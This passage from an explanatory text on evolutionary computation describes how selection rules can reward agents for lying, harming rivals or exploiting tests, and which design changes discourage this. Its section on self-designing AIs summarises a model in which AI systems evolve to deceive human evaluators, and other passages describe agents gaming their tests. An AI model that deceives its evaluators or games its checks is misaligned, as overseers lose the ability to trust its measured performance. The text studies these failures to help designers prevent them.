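Testing agents alone, as in the maze experiment, prevents them from harming each other, but it also prevents them from evolving skills that depend on others. Robots that never met could not have evolved to work together to push the large tokens, and Sims's creatures could not have evolved to defend a cube without an opponent. Agents tested alone can also still exploit the test itself, as Sims's falling creatures did.

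A less drastic option is to let agents interact only with partners that are not competing for the same places. Digital Red Queen did this by having each candidate fight earlier champions. If each candidate in the example met four fixed partners, one whose lie lost it a point would score 19 while honest candidates scored 20 with their own partners, so such lies would disappear. A lie that earned a point would still spread, because its sender would score 21. Fixed partners also never adapt, so candidates may evolve tricks that work only on them.

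Designers can also block particular actions, but this works only if they anticipate the other actions that could achieve the same result. Ray's write protection stopped Tierra's programs from overwriting each other, but hyper-parasites then evolved to capture other programs' processors. Avida prevented this too by giving each program a private address space, but that also eliminated the parasites and the defences against them that made Tierra interesting to study.

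If designers remove the contested resource, agents can still interact but have less reason to harm each other. If the Lausanne robots hid food only to protect their places beside it, making room there for all ten would have removed that reason, though the researchers did not test this. Abundant food would remove only selfish harm. Under a relative score, the lie in the example gives its sender a lead of 2 even if it lowers the sender's own score and there is nothing to fight over.

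### Changing which agents compete

If a program ranks groups by their mean score, a lie lowers the liar's chances of being copied even when it gains the liar a point, because the victims lose more. When the Lausanne group ranked colonies of unrelated robots this way, the robots evolved helpful signals instead of hiding food.

Group ranking does not remove every liar, though. If the other groups average between 10 and 16 points, the liar's group still ranks first with 17.4, and the program copies the liar along with the agents it misled. Poor foragers can also be copied because their colony-mates forage well. This may be why unrelated robots under colony selection foraged worst among the Lausanne colonies without working lights.

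Rivalry can also arise between groups. If several groups share an arena, one can improve its rank by harming the others, and the arithmetic for the five agents also applies to five groups. The Lausanne colonies could not harm each other because each foraged separately.

Raising relatedness can discourage harm even when the program still ranks individuals. Suppose the five agents are one group among many. The selfish lie gains the liar 1 point and loses the victims 12 in total, so by Hamilton's rule its net value is 1 − 12*r*, where *r* is the relatedness between group members. Selection favours the lie among unrelated agents, but not when *r* is above 1/12.

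Waibel and colleagues tested whether such a threshold predicts how robots evolve. They simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed food items to a white wall. One output of each robot's neural network determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or shared it. A robot that kept the reward earned *c* points, while one that shared it earned nothing and gave the other seven a total of *b* points. Hamilton's rule predicts sharing when *rb* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *r* is greater than *c*/*b*. If *c* is 1, *b* is 2 and *r* is 0.75, for example, *rb* is 1.5, so the rule predicts sharing.

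The researchers combined five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1, with five values of *c*/*b*. To get a relatedness of about 0.25, they filled each group with three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. Every robot's chance of reproducing was proportional to its own points, including those it received from others.

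Sharing became common whenever relatedness exceeded *c*/*b* and rare whenever it was lower. When the two were equal, robots shared about half their items, as they had at the start, and populations differed much more from each other. Both results would be expected if selection favoured neither choice. The rule's usual derivation assumes that mutations have small effects, but the rule worked here even though many had large ones. In a follow-up test, over 40 percent of mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter.

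This is strong evidence that relatedness can control how selfishly simulated robots behave. The experiment concerned sharing rather than attacks or lies, but a robot that keeps an item also gains while its group-mates go without. The experiment's main limitation for designers is that Waibel and colleagues set *c* and *b* themselves. In most tasks, nobody knows these values in advance, and they may change as agents evolve new ways to help or harm. Designers who use clones don't need to estimate them, because at a relatedness of 1 selection favours whatever raises the group's total fitness.

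Cloning also has drawbacks. With 200 groups of eight robots, a program can test up to 1,600 different genomes per generation if the robots are unrelated, but only 200 if each group consists of clones. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) add in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* that cloning requires a central coordinator, so it does not suit robots that keep learning from each other after deployment. Designers could instead reward such robots for their individual contributions to the group, but these are generally impractical to calculate. An exact calculation has to consider every possible subset of the group, over a billion for 30 robots. Cazenille and colleagues warn that even a slight mismatch between a robot's interests and the group's can lower the group's performance, and that evolving communication is subject to the same competitive pressure.

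Repeated meetings let an agent stop helping a partner that has not helped it, but they did not substitute for relatedness in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (André and Nolfi, 2016). The study simulated pairs of foraging robots that occasionally got stuck. A robot that stayed beside its stuck partner freed it five times faster, but lost foraging time. Robots paired with clones evolved to help about four times as often as expected by chance. Unrelated robots helped only about a seventh as often as expected by chance, which means they actively avoided helping.

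The researchers then gave unrelated robots a record of how often their partner had helped them. After 2,000 generations in each of ten runs, the robots still almost never helped. When André and Nolfi directly rewarded robots for returning help, they could breed reciprocators, which did well once they were common enough to meet each other. But the closest reciprocating genome they found differed from a selfish one in 15 places, and robots with only some of the changes foraged badly. When the researchers added one ready-made reciprocator per generation, helping persisted in all 15 runs. A designer who wants to rely on reciprocity may therefore need to add reciprocators to the population first.

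### Changing the score

Scoring each agent in task units, such as a creature's own distance from Sims's cube, removes any reward for harm that the formula itself creates. But selection still compares the scores. If the five agents in the example compete only with each other for places, the liar's 19 beats the others' 17, even though neither score includes a rival's result. Scoring in task units works best when the program compares agents from many separate groups, but even then selfish harm is still rewarded.

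Designers can set a pass mark and give every agent that reaches it the same chance of reproducing. If the mark is 15 points, an agent that finishes on 19 has no reproductive advantage over agents that finish on 17. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) calls such a mark a minimal criterion, the least an organism must do to be allowed offspring.

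Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, applied the idea to a population of mazes and a population of agents that had to solve them. Each population had its own criterion for reproducing. For example, a maze might have to be solved by at least one agent before it could leave offspring. A single run produced a wide variety of increasingly complex mazes, along with agents that solved them. This result shows that evolution can make progress without ranking agents. Brant and Stanley were studying open-ended evolution rather than harm, however, so it doesn't show that this approach reduces attacks.

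Whether selection rewards lying depends on the pass mark and on how many agents lie. With a pass mark of 18, the lie in the example makes all four victims fail, and the liar's offspring can fill every place. With a pass mark of 15, a single liar neither gains nor loses, so selection does not remove lying, which may spread by chance. If two of the five agents then lie, and the effects add up, each liar finishes on 16 and each honest agent on 14. Only the liars pass, so selection now favours lying. If three agents lie, the liars finish on 13 and the others on 11, and nobody passes.

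A low pass mark also weakens selection for skill, because an agent that scores 15 reproduces as readily as one that scores 20. Making the task harder, as the evolving mazes did, restores some of that selection, but it also brings more agents close enough to failing that harm can remove them.

### Giving less credit for total victory

Another way to change the score is to stop rewarding agents for beating everyone. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) describes reduced virulence, a method Cartlidge developed with Seth Bullock for coevolving hosts and parasites. The idea came from natural parasites, which may spread less if they kill their hosts too quickly. The myxoma virus killed more than 99 percent of infected rabbits when it was released in Australia in 1950, but milder strains later became common because their hosts had more time to pass them on.

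In the artificial version, the program first divides each parasite's number of wins by that of the most successful parasite in its generation. The result, *x*, is therefore 1 for the most successful parasite, even if it did not win every contest. The parasite's fitness is

*f* = 2*x*/*v* − *x*²/*v*²

where *v* is the virulence, a number between 0.5 and 1 that the designer chooses. Fitness is highest when *x* equals *v*.

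| Wins compared with the best parasite | *v* = 1 | *v* = 0.75 | *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 75 percent | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 50 percent | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 25 percent | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

At *v* = 1, more wins always mean higher fitness. At *v* = 0.75, fitness is highest for a parasite with three quarters as many wins as the top scorer, and a parasite with half as many wins is as fit as the top scorer. If the top scorer beats eight hosts out of ten, the ideal number of wins is six.

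The purpose is to prevent disengagement. Suppose every parasite beats every host, so all the hosts have the same fitness and selection cannot act on them. A mutant parasite that loses a quarter of its contests has a fitness of 1, compared with 0.89 for the rest, so it spreads. Hosts that beat it gain an advantage over those that don't, and selection among the hosts resumes.

In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock tested the method in a simple game between two populations of 25. Each individual was a string of 100 ones and zeros, and the string with more ones won. Mutation favoured the parasites, so without selection they would drift towards 75 ones and the hosts towards 50. In a typical run with *v* = 1, the populations disengaged for about 25 generations and later for another 250. When Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run but changed *v* to 0.75 just before the longer disengagement,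 the populations stayed engaged. With *v* = 0.75 throughout, both populations kept consistently high numbers of ones.

Lowering *v* also weakens the pressure to improve, and at low values the populations tended to settle below the best possible level. The right value is hard to choose in advance because one side's advantage can change during a run. *Autonomous virulence adaptation improves coevolutionary optimization* (2011) describes a method that automatically lowers *v* when parasites win too often and raises it when they win too rarely. In *Substitution of the Fittest*, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021) proposed a method with no parameters to set. When the gap between the populations' average scores widens, the program replaces some of the best members of the leading population with copies of its worst, and does the reverse in the trailing one. In the same kind of simple number game,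 this method kept the populations engaged better than automatic adjustment of *v* and found comparable solutions.

Reduced virulence helps keep a contest informative by making it less rewarding to beat every opponent, but it does less to keep the contest fair, because it ignores how a parasite wins. If the tic-tac-toe network that crashed its opponents had evolved under this rule with *v* = 0.75, the highest fitness would have gone to a network that crashed three quarters as many opponents as the best one. The rule could also favour agents that lose some contests they are able to win, which would make their results a poor guide to their ability.

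### Making false signals costly

A designer can also keep the competition but penalize agents for deceiving each other. Under a relative score, a penalty of more than 2 points would remove the liar's lead in the example, and a penalty of more than 4 would remove the lead from the selfish lie. The program has to identify false signals, which is often possible in a simulation because the designer knows where the food is.

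If the program cannot distinguish honest signals from deceptive ones, the designer can penalize every signal, but this keeps signals honest only if honest senders gain more from signalling than deceptive ones. Suppose a request for food is worth 10 points to a hungry agent and 2 to one that has already eaten. A penalty of 5 points deters only the agent that has eaten, a penalty of 1 deters neither, and a penalty of 11 deters both. Even the 5-point penalty reduces what honest agents gain. When the Lausanne group penalized robots for lighting up, unrelated robots still signalled unreliably. Such a penalty may even encourage concealment, because a robot that hides food by staying dark avoids it.

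In biology, the handicap principle holds that a signal must burden its sender to be honest. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, cite an experiment with blue jays in which honesty persisted when the burden was large and disappeared when it was small. Their own study gives the principle less support. They used the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith designed to show how honest signalling could evolve. One player may be thirsty and can take on a burden to signal for water. The other has the water and decides whether to give it away, which would put its own survival at some risk.

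The players were programs that learned by trial and error instead of evolving. To imitate selection among relatives, each program's reward was its own chance of survival plus the other's chance multiplied by their relatedness. Suppose relatedness is 0.25, the other player is thirsty and will certainly die without water, and giving the water away reduces the donor's chance of survival from 1 to 0.9. The donor's reward is then 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 if it gives the water and 1 if it keeps it. The donor should therefore give the water even without a signal, so the thirsty player doesn't need to lower its own chance of survival by asking.

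In most cases the programs learned to do this, and honest signalling did not emerge. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signals. But they present results only for players that are always thirsty or never thirsty, so a signal could not have given the donor any information that changed between rounds. The study is therefore weak evidence against costly signals where an agent's needs change. It shows that a shared interest can make signals unnecessary, which supports raising relatedness before adding charges.

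### When agents can mislead the evaluator

If a person decides which agents to copy, an agent may also do better by misleading that person. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this for AI systems that design their own successors. In the model, a system's fitness is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants.

Fitness may not rise in this model, because a program may design worse successors. Harris therefore assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which then produces only copies of itself. These copies preserve good designs, and he proves that the population's mean fitness approaches the highest fitness any reachable program could have.

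In one version of the model, fitness is the sum of two parts, one from capability and one from deceiving evaluators. The two parts vary independently across programs, but fitness is highest only when both are at their maximum, so selection raises both capability and deception.

Suppose the best program can gain 10 units of computing power through capability and another 4 through deception. A program that does both then leaves 14 descendants for every 10 left by an equally capable honest program. If one program in a thousand is deceptive at first, deceptive programs outnumber honest ones after 21 generations. People might not notice the change from performance alone, because the deceptive programs are just as capable.

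This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If deception used resources that a program needed for its work, the most successful programs might be less deceptive or less capable at their work. Evaluators in the model never respond to what they observe, whereas real ones might learn to recognise deception. The model leaves out communication and strategic interaction between AIs, so it does not show whether they would evolve to mislead or disable each other.

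Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. Programs would then get no extra computing power for impressing people, which removes the selection pressure to deceive them. But designers could not directly select for qualities that only people can judge, such as whether an explanation is clear.

Harris acknowledges that programs could still evolve to exploit objective criteria. Ofria's organisms, for example, exploited his test even though no person judged them.

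### Testing what has evolved

Testing can reveal harmful strategies that the selection rules failed to discourage. Testing agents against opponents from separate runs can expose tricks that work only on familiar rivals, but not attacks that work on almost everyone. For example, the tic-tac-toe network's distant move would also have beaten an unfamiliar program that stored the whole board.

A log that separated wins by completed row from wins by forfeit would have made that strategy easier to detect, because the network won many games by forfeit. A log can also record where each agent signals and what the receivers do next. Designers can then repeat the evolution with receivers that cannot detect the signal, as the Lausanne researchers did. Both methods depend on someone recording the right behaviour, and repeating the evolution can double the computing time.

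Designers should also check agents where they normally run, as Ofria did in his final repair. A repaired test can fail in a new way, as his did after he randomised its inputs. Designers should therefore let the population evolve again after each repair, because checking the existing agents shows only whether the old exploit still works. Starting one run from the population that evolved the exploit and another from scratch would show whether a new exploit depends on the old one.

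Designers also need to be careful about discarding runs that fail a test, because the harmful runs that remain are the ones the test missed. Suppose half of 100 runs produce a harmful strategy, and a test detects it in 90 percent of those runs without rejecting any harmless ones. If the designer discards every run that fails, 50 harmless runs and five harmful ones remain, so about 9 percent of the remaining runs are harmful. Repeating the same test may not help. A different test that the designer has not used to choose between runs has a better chance of finding the remaining harmful strategies.
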